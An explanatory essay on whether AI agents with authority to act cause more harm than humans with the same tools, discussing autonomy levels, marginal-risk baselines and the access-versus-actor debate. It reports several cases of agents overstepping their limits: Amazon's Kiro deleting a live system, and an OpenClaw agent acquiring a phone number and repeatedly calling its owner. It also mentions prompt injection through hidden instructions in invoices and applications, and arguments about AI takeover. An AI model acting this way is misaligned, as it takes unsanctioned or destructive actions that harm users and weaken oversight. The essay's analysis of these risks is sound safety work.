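# Does giving an AI system authority to act in the world create harms beyond those a human with the same tools could cause?

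## What it means to give an AI system authority to act

An AI system has authority to act when it can do things in the world, such as steer a car, sell shares or delete files, without a person approving each step. People have long had this kind of authority, and some have done great damage with it. It is an open question whether giving it to software adds to the harm or whether the danger comes only from the tools. The following three cases illustrate the question by comparing different actors using the same tool.

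Driverless cars are one example of AI systems with authority to act. In November 2015, Google asked the US road safety regulator who would count as the driver of a vehicle it planned to build without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA (2016) replied that the driver would be "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving", which in Google's design meant the software. Google's project became the company Waymo. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that its driverless service covered 14 cities in September 2026. State data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the company also uses its driving system in the Hyundai IONIQ 5, a model that people buy and drive themselves.

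The brokerage account is a newer case. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood (2026) began to let customers connect their own AI agents to a dedicated trading account, and warned them that an agent may place orders "without your direct input on each transaction". The shares and the order are the same as if the customer had tapped the screen. By late September, Robinhood (2026) counted more than 150,000 customers with such accounts, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. (That is a count of tool uses, and looking up a price is one of them, so the number of trades is smaller.)

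People have argued most directly about giving an AI system a company computer account. In December 2025, an Amazon cloud service that helps customers track their spending went down for 13 hours. The Decoder, citing a *Financial Times* report, wrote that Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, had decided to delete and recreate a system that customers use. A human engineer with the same account could also have deleted the system.

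### Authority, capability and advice

Executive authority is permission and technical access to act in the world without a person approving each action. Robinhood's customers give an agent permission when they open its account, and access when they connect it to that account. Permission and access do not always match. Amazon said that the engineer involved in the December outage had broader permissions than expected, so the engineer had more access than the company had meant to allow.

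Capability, unlike authority, is what a system can do regardless of what anyone lets it do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give a system separately from how capable it is. A very capable system has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre one can have a lot if its job is narrow and someone lets it run unattended.

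Users of the same AI system can give it different amounts of authority to act alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Newer users let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish a system's agency, the range of things it can do with its tools, from its autonomy, the extent to which it works without its user. Their example is a program that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can only use a calculator. It has high autonomy but low agency, so there is little to fear from it. Executive authority is worrying only when a system has both.

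An AI system may also only give advice. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a chatbot that advises a human hacker with a system that plans and carries out the break-in itself. The chatbot's effect on the world depends entirely on what the hacker does with the advice. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes smart glasses that talk the wearer through a task while the wearer does the work. Both the hacker and the wearer can decline the advice. How much protection this gives depends on whether they are paying attention, because someone who approves every suggestion unread has in practice handed over most of the authority.

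An AI system can affect the physical world without controlling a robot. Toner and colleagues note that a system confined to the internet can hire people through online platforms or have goods delivered to an address.

### From text to action

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools to finish a task. Anthropic applies the term to any AI system with tools that let it take actions, while Toner and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that increases with the complexity of a system's goals and surroundings, how much it plans for itself and how directly it acts. The definition here includes choice to distinguish agents from systems such as a trading program that sells whenever a price crosses a fixed line. Such a program has authority to act but chooses almost nothing, and programs like it were used in markets long before language models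 existed.

Most current agents have a language model at the centre, and a language model by itself only produces text. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, turns the text into action. With a brokerage account, it goes roughly like this:

1. The customer states a goal, for example to keep technology shares below a third of the portfolio. The scaffolding passes the goal to the model along with a list of available tools, such as "get price" and "place order".
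2. The model produces a request in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in the details: place order, sell, ten shares, this company.
3. The scaffolding or the broker's software checks the request against whatever limits exist. If the customer has asked to approve trades, everything stops here until the customer answers.
4. The request goes to the broker's computers under the account's credentials, and the broker carries it out. Money moves.
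5. The result comes back to the model as more text. The model produces the next request, and the loop runs until the task is finished or something stops it.

Removing the check in step 3 completely changes the system's authority, but the model does the same thing whether or not anyone reviews its requests. This is why the move from chatbot to agent turned out to be small. Toner and colleagues made this point in 2024, when the results were still poor. They asked one agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. By early January 2026, according to Anthropic, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code lasted more than 45 minutes.

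A driverless car runs a similar loop, in which sensors supply the input and the steering and brakes carry out the output. But it has no practical equivalent of step 3 because, as Chai and Railton point out, it has to make split-second decisions with no time to consult a human controller.

### From approving every step to approving none

Feng and colleagues divide the range between full review and no review into five levels, each named after the user's role.

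| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What is left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; its suggestions wait for approval | Planning and directing all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Editing the plan, doing the other tasks, taking over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for guidance | Giving feedback and requesting changes, often with no way to take over |
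| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs sign-off | Supplying passwords, approving consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Plans, acts and works around obstacles by itself | Reading the activity log and, in an emergency, switching it off |

An agent has almost no executive authority at level 1, gains more as it takes on whole tasks, and has complete authority at level 5. The top two levels differ less than they appear to in the table. Feng and colleagues say that if a level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone, the two carry similar risks. They also worry about users who approve actions without checking them.

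Robinhood's service can cross that boundary with one setting. *Put institutional power to work*, the product page for the agents that Robinhood is building into its own app, says that customers approve each trade by default but can turn approval off. The arrangement is level 4 with approval on and close to level 5 with it off, since the main protections left during trading are then the limits set beforehand, a feed of the agent's actions and a way to disconnect it. The same page warns that AI-driven strategies may move quickly and be difficult to stop in real time. This is a problem when approval is off, because stopping the agent is then most of the control the customer has left.

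Driving has an older scale, with levels that are numbered differently. In NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a level 2 car helps with steering and speed while "you drive, you monitor". At level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. At levels 4 and 5 the person just rides. A level 4 system works only within a limited service area, while a level 5 system works on all roads. The step from level 4 to level 5 is therefore a change in capability, since the passenger has no more say over the driving.

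### The question, and three things "new harm" can mean

Suppose a person and an AI system have the same tools, permissions and task, and neither needs approval for each action. Is the expected harm greater, or different in kind, when the AI system acts? The marginal harm is the expected harm from the AI system minus the expected harm from the person. It depends on which person is chosen for the comparison, and it can be negative, for example if driving software drives better than that person.

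Much of the writing on the dangers of AI agents does not compare them with humans who have the same tools. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy introduces new classes of AI risk and worsens existing ones. Chai and Railton write of risks "unique to AI systems that can act in the world on their own". Both statements may well be true, but they mainly compare AI that acts alone with AI that does not. A driverless taxi is certainly more dangerous than a chatbot, because a chatbot cannot crash a taxi, but this doesn't show whether it is more dangerous than a taxi with a human driver.

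The phrase "new harm" causes trouble of its own, because it can mean at least three things.

Harm "beyond those a human with the same tools could cause" can mean a kind of harm that no human could cause with those tools. A candidate would be a single fault in a driving system that made cars in 14 cities misread the same road marking on the same morning. No single driver could do that, though it is fair to ask whether a large group of drivers could. This standard is demanding because one good human precedent is enough to show that a harm doesn't meet it.

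"Harms beyond those a human could cause" can mean more of a familiar harm. Drivers already hit pedestrians and engineers already delete live systems, so the claim would be that these things happen more often, or do more damage, when software is in charge. Testing that claim takes rates, such as crashes per million miles or deleted systems per thousand maintenance jobs, because a striking example proves very little.

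Harm "beyond" what a human could cause can also mean a familiar harm with a new cause. Customers have lost their savings before, but now the loss could happen because an agent followed instructions hidden in a web page. Total losses might not rise, but the new cause still matters because existing safeguards are designed for the old ones. An eye test for drivers, for example, keeps some dangerous people off the road but does nothing to prevent a software fault in a self-driving car.

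A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and a fair amount of the disagreement about AI agents seems to come from people defending different claims.

One of the two intuitions behind the disagreement is that the danger comes from the access a system is given. Amazon blamed its December outage on a misconfigured role and said the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. Chai and Railton acknowledge that the greatest threat for now may come from how people design, train, use and misuse AI agents.

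On the other view, it matters who or what is acting. Gizmodo granted that a person could have made the same error at Amazon, but replied that no person did. Chai and Railton give a reason to expect a difference. They argue that evolution favoured social dispositions in humans, while AI agents have had no such history, and that people understand these agents' likely behaviour much less well than one another's.

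Both intuitions compare AI systems with humans, so evidence can only decide between them if it covers both. Experiments can do this by giving people and AI systems the same task and the same access. Records from roads and markets cover enormous numbers of events with real stakes, but they take more work to interpret. More than 1.5 million rides in a month will almost certainly include some collisions, and the count means little until it is compared with the number human drivers have over the same distance on similar streets.

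Incident reports are harder still to use this way, because an AI agent that deletes a live system makes the news more often than an engineer who does the same. Amazon also said that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but one outage can neither confirm nor refute a claim about rates. Surveys of how much authority people have handed over measure exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could occur, rather than harm itself. Without exposure figures for both humans and AI systems, nobody can turn a list of incidents into rates to compare.

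## Which human to compare with, and how to calculate the difference

The baseline for marginal harm need not be a person. It is whoever or whatever would otherwise do the job. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a risk framework from the Australian research group Data61, write the calculation in this general form:

marginal risk = risk of the new system − risk of the baseline

An analyst calculates the expected harm from the AI system and from the human by multiplying the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results over a set period, such as a month. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on monitoring and regulating AI risk, defines risk the same way and notes that the figure depends on the conditions of use as well as the model. The same agent can therefore cause more harm than the human at one company and less at another.

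At a hypothetical company, clerks make 10,000 payments a month and get 0.2% of them wrong. A wrong payment costs $1,000 on average, so the company loses $20,000 a month to 20 errors. An AI agent with the same bank access gets 0.05% wrong, so its 5 errors cost $5,000. The marginal harm is $5,000 minus $20,000, or −$15,000 a month.

The result is better stated in dollars, injuries or hours of outage than as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates why with the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more additional deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

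### Six baselines for one agent

The −$15,000 figure depends on comparing the agent with those particular clerks. In the table below, the agent always makes 10,000 payments and loses $5,000, and only the baseline changes. The error rates are made up but not outlandish.

| Baseline | Error rate | Payments a month | Loss under the baseline | Marginal harm of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary clerk | 0.2% | 2,000 | $4,000 | +$1,000 |
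| Five ordinary clerks, covering the agent's hours | 0.2% | 10,000 | $20,000 | −$15,000 |
| Five careful clerks who check everything twice | 0.04% | 10,000 | $4,000 | +$1,000 |
| Five clerks who take advice from an AI system | 0.03% | 10,000 | $3,000 | +$2,000 |
| Older payment software with fixed rules | 0.1% | 10,000 | $10,000 | −$5,000 |
| Nobody makes the payments | none | 0 | $0 | +$5,000 |

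The agent looks worse than a single clerk only because it does five times the work. An agent that runs round the clock works 720 hours in a 30-day month, and a full-time clerk works about 160, so it takes four or five clerks to cover the agent's hours. The comparison may be unfair even when the hours are equal, because an agent can also do more in each hour. If it does, the loss per payment is a better measure.

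Whether to compare the agent with ordinary or careful clerks depends on who would otherwise do the work. If the company employs ordinary clerks, the agent saves it money. Comparing the agent with careful clerks instead shows whether it is as good as a person can reasonably be. An agent can easily pass one test and fail the other, so two people who quote different results will disagree about the same agent without either being wrong.

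Clerks who take AI advice are probably the best baseline for measuring the effect of authority. Replacing an unaided clerk with an agent changes both the knowledge behind each payment and whether a person approves it. If the same model advises the clerk in one case and makes the payments itself in the other, its knowledge is available in both, so most of the remaining difference comes from the authority to act. In the table that difference is $2,000 a month, and it would shrink towards zero if the clerks accepted the advice without reading it.

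Sometimes the right baseline is nobody doing the task. A Robinhood customer who would have left the money alone without an agent should compare the agent's trading losses with no trading at all. For the payments company, that baseline would be misleading, because unpaid suppliers charge late fees and eventually stop delivering, and the $0 in the table leaves out both effects.

Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the difference against each declared baseline (they list human-only work, the previous system and no system) instead of choosing one. This is sensible, but it lets readers pick the answer they like. A same-tools comparison gives the person and the AI system the same access, permissions and task. This narrows the choice somewhat, because it rules out comparing an agent that can move money with a clerk who can't.

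### The baselines in driving and transport law

Regulators have had to choose a baseline for driverless cars because they must decide when one is safe enough to allow on the road. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets two aims for the principles ministers will use to judge these cars. The cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads should be safer with them than without them.

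A careful and competent driver is better than the average one, according to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation on its draft principles, because the average includes people who are drunk, impaired or distracted. Britain's law commissions had earlier proposed three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful driver
- as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault
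- safer overall than the average driver

Everyone who replied to the commissions agreed that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but beyond that they disagreed. The choice of standard matters because a car that is safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one would fail the careful-driver test, even though replacing average drivers with it would save lives. The government made a related argument against a standard stricter than the careful-driver test. It expects cars that match a careful driver to make the roads safer, and thinks a stricter standard would delay them.

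The draft principles also restrict the human data used for comparison, which should come from comparable places and circumstances and from drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This is hard to achieve with ordinary crash records, which include all drivers. The government declined to set a numerical target such as "x% fewer collisions", partly because British fleets are too small to give statistically significant results and partly because some police forces' collision records are unreliable. For now, the careful driver standard describes behaviour but doesn't specify a crash rate. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is working on a test for automated lane keeping, defines the driver more concretely, as someone good enough to be admitted to training as a driving examiner.

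The same human driver has since become the international standard. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must show that a system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the system may not rely on software that modifies itself as it learns on the road, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The ban on self-modification also keeps the comparison valid, because it ensures that the system on the road still runs the software that passed the test.

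European transport regulation has a principle, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, that uses a different baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) translates it as "globally at least as good". A new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, regardless of how well a careful human would do the same job. If the payments company's fixed-rule software were the state of the art, the AI agent would pass ($5,000 against $10,000), although it loses more than the careful clerks do.

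A system can be at least as good overall and still move harm from one group to another, for example from passengers to cyclists. To prevent this, the British draft includes a separate principle that self-driving vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

### When cheapness raises the volume

So far we have assumed that the agent makes as many payments as the clerks. But an agent costs much less per payment, and people tend to do more of something when it gets cheaper. Suppose the company raises the volume to 50,000 payments a month. At an error rate of 0.05%, the agent makes 25 errors and loses $25,000. That is $5,000 more than the clerks lost, even though each payment is only a quarter as likely to go wrong.

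Expected harm is the number of payments times the error rate times the loss per error. The agent's error rate is a quarter of the clerks', so total harm falls only if the volume grows less than fourfold. At 40,000 payments, the agent makes 20 errors, as many as the clerks did. Harm per action and total harm can move in opposite directions, so anyone who claims that an AI system is safer needs to specify which they mean. The two aims of the British Act cover both. A fleet of cars that are each safer than a careful driver could still lead to more crashes in total if cheap rides put enough extra cars on the road.

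A reasonable objection to the $25,000 figure is that five clerks could not have made 50,000 payments. At their error rate, that many payments would have led to 100 errors and $100,000 of harm, so the agent caused $75,000 less harm than a larger team of clerks would have. Both comparisons are arithmetically right, but the $75,000 saving is real only if the company would otherwise have hired the larger team. If it would have stayed at 10,000 payments, the agent has added $5,000 of harm.

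Added harm may still be worth accepting, because the extra payments can do some good. The 40,000 extra payments add $20,000 of losses, or 50 cents each. If they go to suppliers who would otherwise have waited weeks to be paid, the benefit of each payment could easily exceed 50 cents. But if staff let the agent pay every doubtful invoice because paying has become cheaper than checking, most of the benefit goes to people who send doubtful invoices.

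Benefits should therefore count in the decision, but listing them next to the marginal harm is clearer than subtracting them from it, because the people who gain are often not the people who lose. For example, the company saves on wages while a supplier waits for money that went to the wrong account. The monthly total also leaves out how the losses are spread over time, and 25 errors in one minute may be much worse than 25 over a month.

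### Six steps for estimating marginal harm

In a real company, the analyst has to estimate the two error rates. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk. The paper uses them to examine whether releasing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) helps criminals more than closed models or a web search already do. The steps carry over fairly well to authority to act, although most of the harm there comes from accidents rather than criminals.

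1. Identify the threat. Kapoor and colleagues want the analyst to name the misuse, the way it would happen, and who would do it with what resources. For an agent, this means naming the action, the access it requires and the route to harm. "The agent pays a forged invoice because the invoice contains hidden instructions" is specific enough to study, and "the agent goes wrong" isn't.
2. Estimate the existing risk. How often do people with this access already cause this harm? *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to do this from historical frequencies, past cases and expert review, but adds that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline. For an agent with a company account that seems too quick. Employees embezzle and sabotage, and their record is at least a rough baseline for an agent that works against its employer.
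3. List the existing defences. For payments these include spending limits, a second signature and the bank's fraud checks. They have to be the same on both sides. Comparing an agent that has no spending limit with a clerk who has one measures the effect of the limit.
4. Look for evidence of marginal harm given those defences. Some failures only duplicate what people already do, such as a mistyped account number, and existing checks catch them. Others get past the checks or overwhelm them. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of AI-generated child abuse images, which may be too numerous for the police to handle. In the payments company, a manager who can sign off 10,000 payments a month cannot properly sign off 50,000.
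5. Ask how easily new defences could reduce the harm. The company could hold every payment to a new account for a day, which would cost little and stop many errors by clerks and agents alike. If a cheap fix removes the difference, the marginal harm is real but temporary.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that next month's version of the model will have the same error rate, or that volume will stay at 10,000.

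Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They argue that this explains some of the disagreement over open models, because the studies covered different steps and made different assumptions.

They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searching for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because non-experts could now make such images on a phone and good defences were scarce. They made both judgements in February 2024. The one about software flaws rested on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved, so it is no guide to the models of 2026.

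The method is less widely used than the term. Most evaluations of open models still do not compare them systematically with existing tools and models, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete analysis includes no way to weigh benefits against harms and covers only risks that somebody has already thought of. The second gap is probably more serious for agents. After centuries of people making payments, most of the ways clerks fail are well known, but agents have been in use for only a few years, so more of their failures are probably still unknown.

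### When nobody knows the right answer

A wrong payment is usually discovered when the supplier complains. In other jobs, no one finds out which decisions were wrong, so neither the human's error rate nor the AI's can be calculated. Chen and colleagues designed MARIA for these jobs. They list four reasons why the correct answer may be missing: it may be unknowable (if a judge keeps a defendant in custody, nobody learns what the defendant would have done on bail), it may arrive years late, it may cost too much to establish, or the organisation may prefer not to collect it.

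Their solution is to compare how the two systems behave, using measures that don't require a correct answer. There are three groups of measures, and evaluators can use whichever suit the task:

- Predictability is whether a system gives the same output when it repeats a task, or when someone rewords the input without changing the meaning.
- Capability covers benchmark scores, speed, cost and agreement with human reviewers. High capability is a mixed result in this framework, because Chen and colleagues assume that a more capable system can also do more damage if nobody controls it.
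- Interaction dominance comes from games between the systems, such as debates in which each tries to change the other's position.

One system counts as better than another only if it is at least as good on every chosen measure and better on at least one. If neither system meets this standard, the two are not comparable, and saying so is more honest than ranking them by a weighted average.

Chen and colleagues tried the first half of the procedure on an organisation that scores applications. Two people rate each application from 1 to 5, and a third steps in if their weighted scores differ by more than a set amount, such as one point. The proposal was to replace one of the first two reviewers with a language model. Chen and colleagues had each application scored ten times under identical instructions, and also reworded and reordered the texts. Both the people and the model were stable across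 repeats, though the model was slightly more sensitive to rewording. The model agreed with the human reviewers less than they agreed with one another. There were also signs that the new arrangement might favour large vendors, and it made it possible to hide instructions in the applications.

This information is useful, but MARIA counts a more consistent system as less risky, and a consistent system can still be unsafe. An agent that sends every payment for one supplier to the same wrong account is perfectly consistent, yet it does much more harm than a less consistent clerk who gets the account right nine times out of ten. Agreement with people has a similar weakness, since a low score may mean that the model is wrong or that the reviewers share a bias.

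The case study also assumes that the AI system brings no new kind of risk large enough to overwhelm the existing safeguards. This may be fair for a system that scores documents, but whether an agent with authority to move money brings such a risk is part of what the comparison is supposed to find out. Chen and colleagues suggest saving the few available expert checks for critical cases in which people and the AI system disagree. That would help, but it would miss the errors that both make.

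### Objections to marginal reasoning

Many critics accept how marginal harm is calculated but distrust how people use the result. Their main worry is that small increases add up. Suppose the payments company updates its agent every month and accepts any version that raises monthly losses by no more than $500 over the previous version. After 30 updates, monthly losses could have risen from $5,000 to $20,000. The agent would then have lost its whole advantage over the clerks, even though every version passed the test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, called this "risk creep" in a 2025 report.

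The reply is that the company went wrong by moving the baseline each month. If it had kept comparing the agent with the clerks, it would have seen the gain disappear. But the Frontier Model Forum also points out that fixed baselines can go out of date, because the world changes for reasons unrelated to the new system. If fraudsters become more skilful, the clerks' old error rate is too low to use as a baseline, because the same clerks would make more errors today. The best answer is probably to have a few people keep doing a sample of the work, though this costs money and only works while they stay in practice.

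The baseline can also shift as AI spreads. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) separate a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used. With a post-AI baseline, each new model can look safe compared with the last while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

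The same could happen with clerks. If by 2030 every clerk approves an AI system's suggestions with little thought, comparing an agent with "a human" will mean comparing two AI systems, and the difference will be close to zero however large the losses are. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers make clear which baseline they use. It seems best to report both for authority to act, because the pre-AI figure shows how much has changed since people did the work alone and the post-AI figure shows what this agent adds.

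Some companies use their rivals' models as the baseline. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, relaxing their own adds little risk. This argument is somewhat persuasive for misuse, since a criminal needs only one badly protected model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that the same reasoning could also lead every company to act recklessly because it expects the others to.

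The argument for using a competitor's system as the baseline mostly fails for accidents. Williams and colleagues note that accidents are likely to increase with the number of people exposed. If one company's agent misdirects payments, that company's suppliers are harmed whether or not a rival uses an equally bad agent. Most of the harm from AI systems with authority to act comes from accidents like this.

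The remaining objection is that the total harm can be unacceptable even when the difference is small. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have developed the cancer even without working at that mine. Courts in some countries would reject that argument and hold every owner liable.

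Older industries guard against this with absolute limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites US aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, regardless of the risk at other plants.

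An absolute limit can't replace the comparison, though. Human drivers would fail any limit as strict as aviation's, and a regulator who applied one only to driverless cars could keep them off the road even if they were safer than human drivers. Absolute risk is also harder to measure, since catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. The two tests work reasonably well together if we use the comparison to choose who should do a job and the limit to cap the harm anyone doing it may cause. A company that could not survive losing $1 million in a day needs a cap on daily payments whether clerks or AI agents make them.

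## The argument that access, not the actor, sets the limit of harm

Some people expect the marginal harm of an AI system to be close to zero against any sensible human baseline, because they think the danger lies in the tools. Their argument goes like this:

1. Tools and permissions limit the damage that anyone can do with them.
2. People already hold these tools and permissions.
3. Some of those people are malicious, and many more are careless.
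4. Society survives them because it limits the tools, for example with spending caps, second signatures and backups.
5. Therefore an AI system with the same access adds little harm.

Amazon made a short version of this argument when it said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused its December outage. But the conclusion follows from the four premises only if we also assume that an AI system would use the access about as well, and about as much, as people do.

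### Testing the premises

Tools limit the damage an actor can do, but most harm falls far below that limit, and marginal harm is calculated from expected harm, not the worst case. Suppose the bank caps the payments company's account at $500,000 a day. A thief among the clerks could send away $15 million in a 30-day month, while the clerks' ordinary mistakes cost $20,000. Someone else with the same account could do 750 times as much damage as the clerks do now without exceeding the cap.

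The limit on harm is also hard to determine when the tools are open-ended, as a web browser or a command line is, rather than built for one task, like a payment form. Bhatt, in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, describes an agent that Alex Finn, an app developer, built with OpenClaw, a personal assistant program. The agent had no telephone one evening, but overnight it acquired a phone number and connected itself to a voice system, and the next day it called Finn until he picked up.

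People already have each of these tools, though rarely all at once. A company usually gives the bank login to the finance department and the server passwords to the engineers. A personal agent may have access to all its owner's messages, calendar, contacts and files, and Bhatt points out that anyone who breaks into the agent gets access to all of it. The owner has the same combined access, so the premise that a human already has the same tools holds if the agent is compared with its owner. The premise is much weaker if the agent is compared with a human assistant, because few people would give an assistant that much access.

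The argument depends on how many people are malicious or careless. A company whose clerks steal once in a decade can manage with weak checks, but the same checks would ruin a company where one clerk in ten is a thief. Existing limits suit the usual mix of people, so they may be too loose if AI systems go wrong more often than people do, or in different places.

The argument's weakest premise is that limits on tools are what keep society safe. Employers also check references, courts punish thieves and colleagues refuse to help. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) gives the example of the CIA, which no doubt has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. If access controls were enough, it wouldn't need to vet anyone. Because safeguards like these usually accompany limits on tools, we have seldom seen how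 well the limits work by themselves.

Most of the remaining problems with this argument come from the word "same" in its conclusion. Two actors with the same access have the same permissions, but they may differ in skill and in how many hours they can work. An expert intruder can do far more with a login to a company network than someone who can't program, and an AI agent can work round the clock.

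The number of actors can also increase. A company that trusts ten engineers with its live systems might run a thousand cheap agents. If each agent did as much work as an engineer and was equally safe, the company could have a hundred times as many accidents. A reply to the access argument's best-known defenders, published by O'Reilly, makes a similar point about hiring. When employers rejected qualified women and minority applicants in the past, a person had to make each decision. Software with the same authority removes that need, and its speed and the ability to copy it make the difference larger.

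A defender of the access argument can repair it by also holding skill, hours and the number of actors equal. This version is probably close to true, but the situation it describes hardly ever occurs, because companies buy agents to work longer hours for less money.

### Capability and power

The best-developed case for relying on limits is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change its environment. They address the fear that AI systems will gain power as their capability rises, and that humans will lose control as a result. They accept that capability will probably keep rising, but they think people can keep power from a capable system, even though they can't count on its goals being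 good. People who fear superintelligence tend to think that nothing can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so its goals must be good.

Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence were the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin's power came from his position. But the example is less comforting than it looks, because he wasn't born into that position and reached it largely by managing other people.

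The limits Narayanan and Kapoor propose come mostly from ordinary engineering. Under the rule of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a preset threshold, and designers make its actions reversible where they can. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every step, because they expect that person to begin approving steps without scrutiny, or the system to lose out to a less safe competitor. They therefore defend giving AI systems authority within narrow bounds.

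Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into giving up passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for marketing or fraud. The most effective defences are spam filters, browser warnings and staff training, which security engineers developed over decades against human criminals. A filter that detects fraudulent links works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that many of the limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, an agent that becomes a much better programmer is still subject to a bank's daily cap on transactions.

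The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence within about a decade, objects that ordinary defences work only against ordinary opponents. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided all security threats into Mossad and not-Mossad. A good password will probably protect you from common criminals, but nothing will protect you from the Israeli secret service. A system far more capable than the people guarding it would belong in the Mossad category.

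This objection applies only if the system is much stronger than its guards and is working against them. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it will be that much stronger, because the guards will have AI tools too. The disagreement over the worst cases is mostly about whether they are right, and neither side can settle it with evidence from spam filters. The objection also has little bearing on accidents. An agent that misreads an invoice isn't trying to get around its spending cap, so the cap limits its mistakes as well as it limits a clerk's.

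The two sides also disagree about how carefully people hand out access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to trust a system with consequential decisions only after it has proved reliable in less critical work. AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and cites an untested update to a website's built-in chatbot in 2025, after which the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" for hours. The rush to open Robinhood's agent accounts has since supported that reply, but an agent there can lose only what is in its own dedicated account, which is the kind of limit that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

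Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument. They also grant that an agent that controlled almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, although they blame the concentration of power more than the AI. Their position has changed little since. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and still treat model alignment as one defence among many. They call resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from shocks, the most neglected of these defences.

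### The comparison with corporations

Skill, hours and numbers have so far been the weak points of the access argument. A corporation exceeds any single person in all three, and people have lived with corporations for centuries. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, takes the argument that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity and tests it by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from human welfare, nobody knows how to give them the right ones, and they can do things far beyond any individual. If the argument were sound, corporations should have ruined the world. They do cause problems, but people mostly keep those under control.

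Grace anticipates the replies that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in, and that corporations may not be clever or coherent enough to take over. She argues that anyone who gives these replies has to add them to the original argument and show that AI systems differ from corporations in those respects.

She also has a more general reason to doubt that capability alone brings power. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day for a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of a modern person's power comes from society, through a job, legal rights and people who listen. An AI system's power would depend on the same things, and people may decide not to grant them. Greater intelligence also achieves less on its own than one might think. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with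 the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

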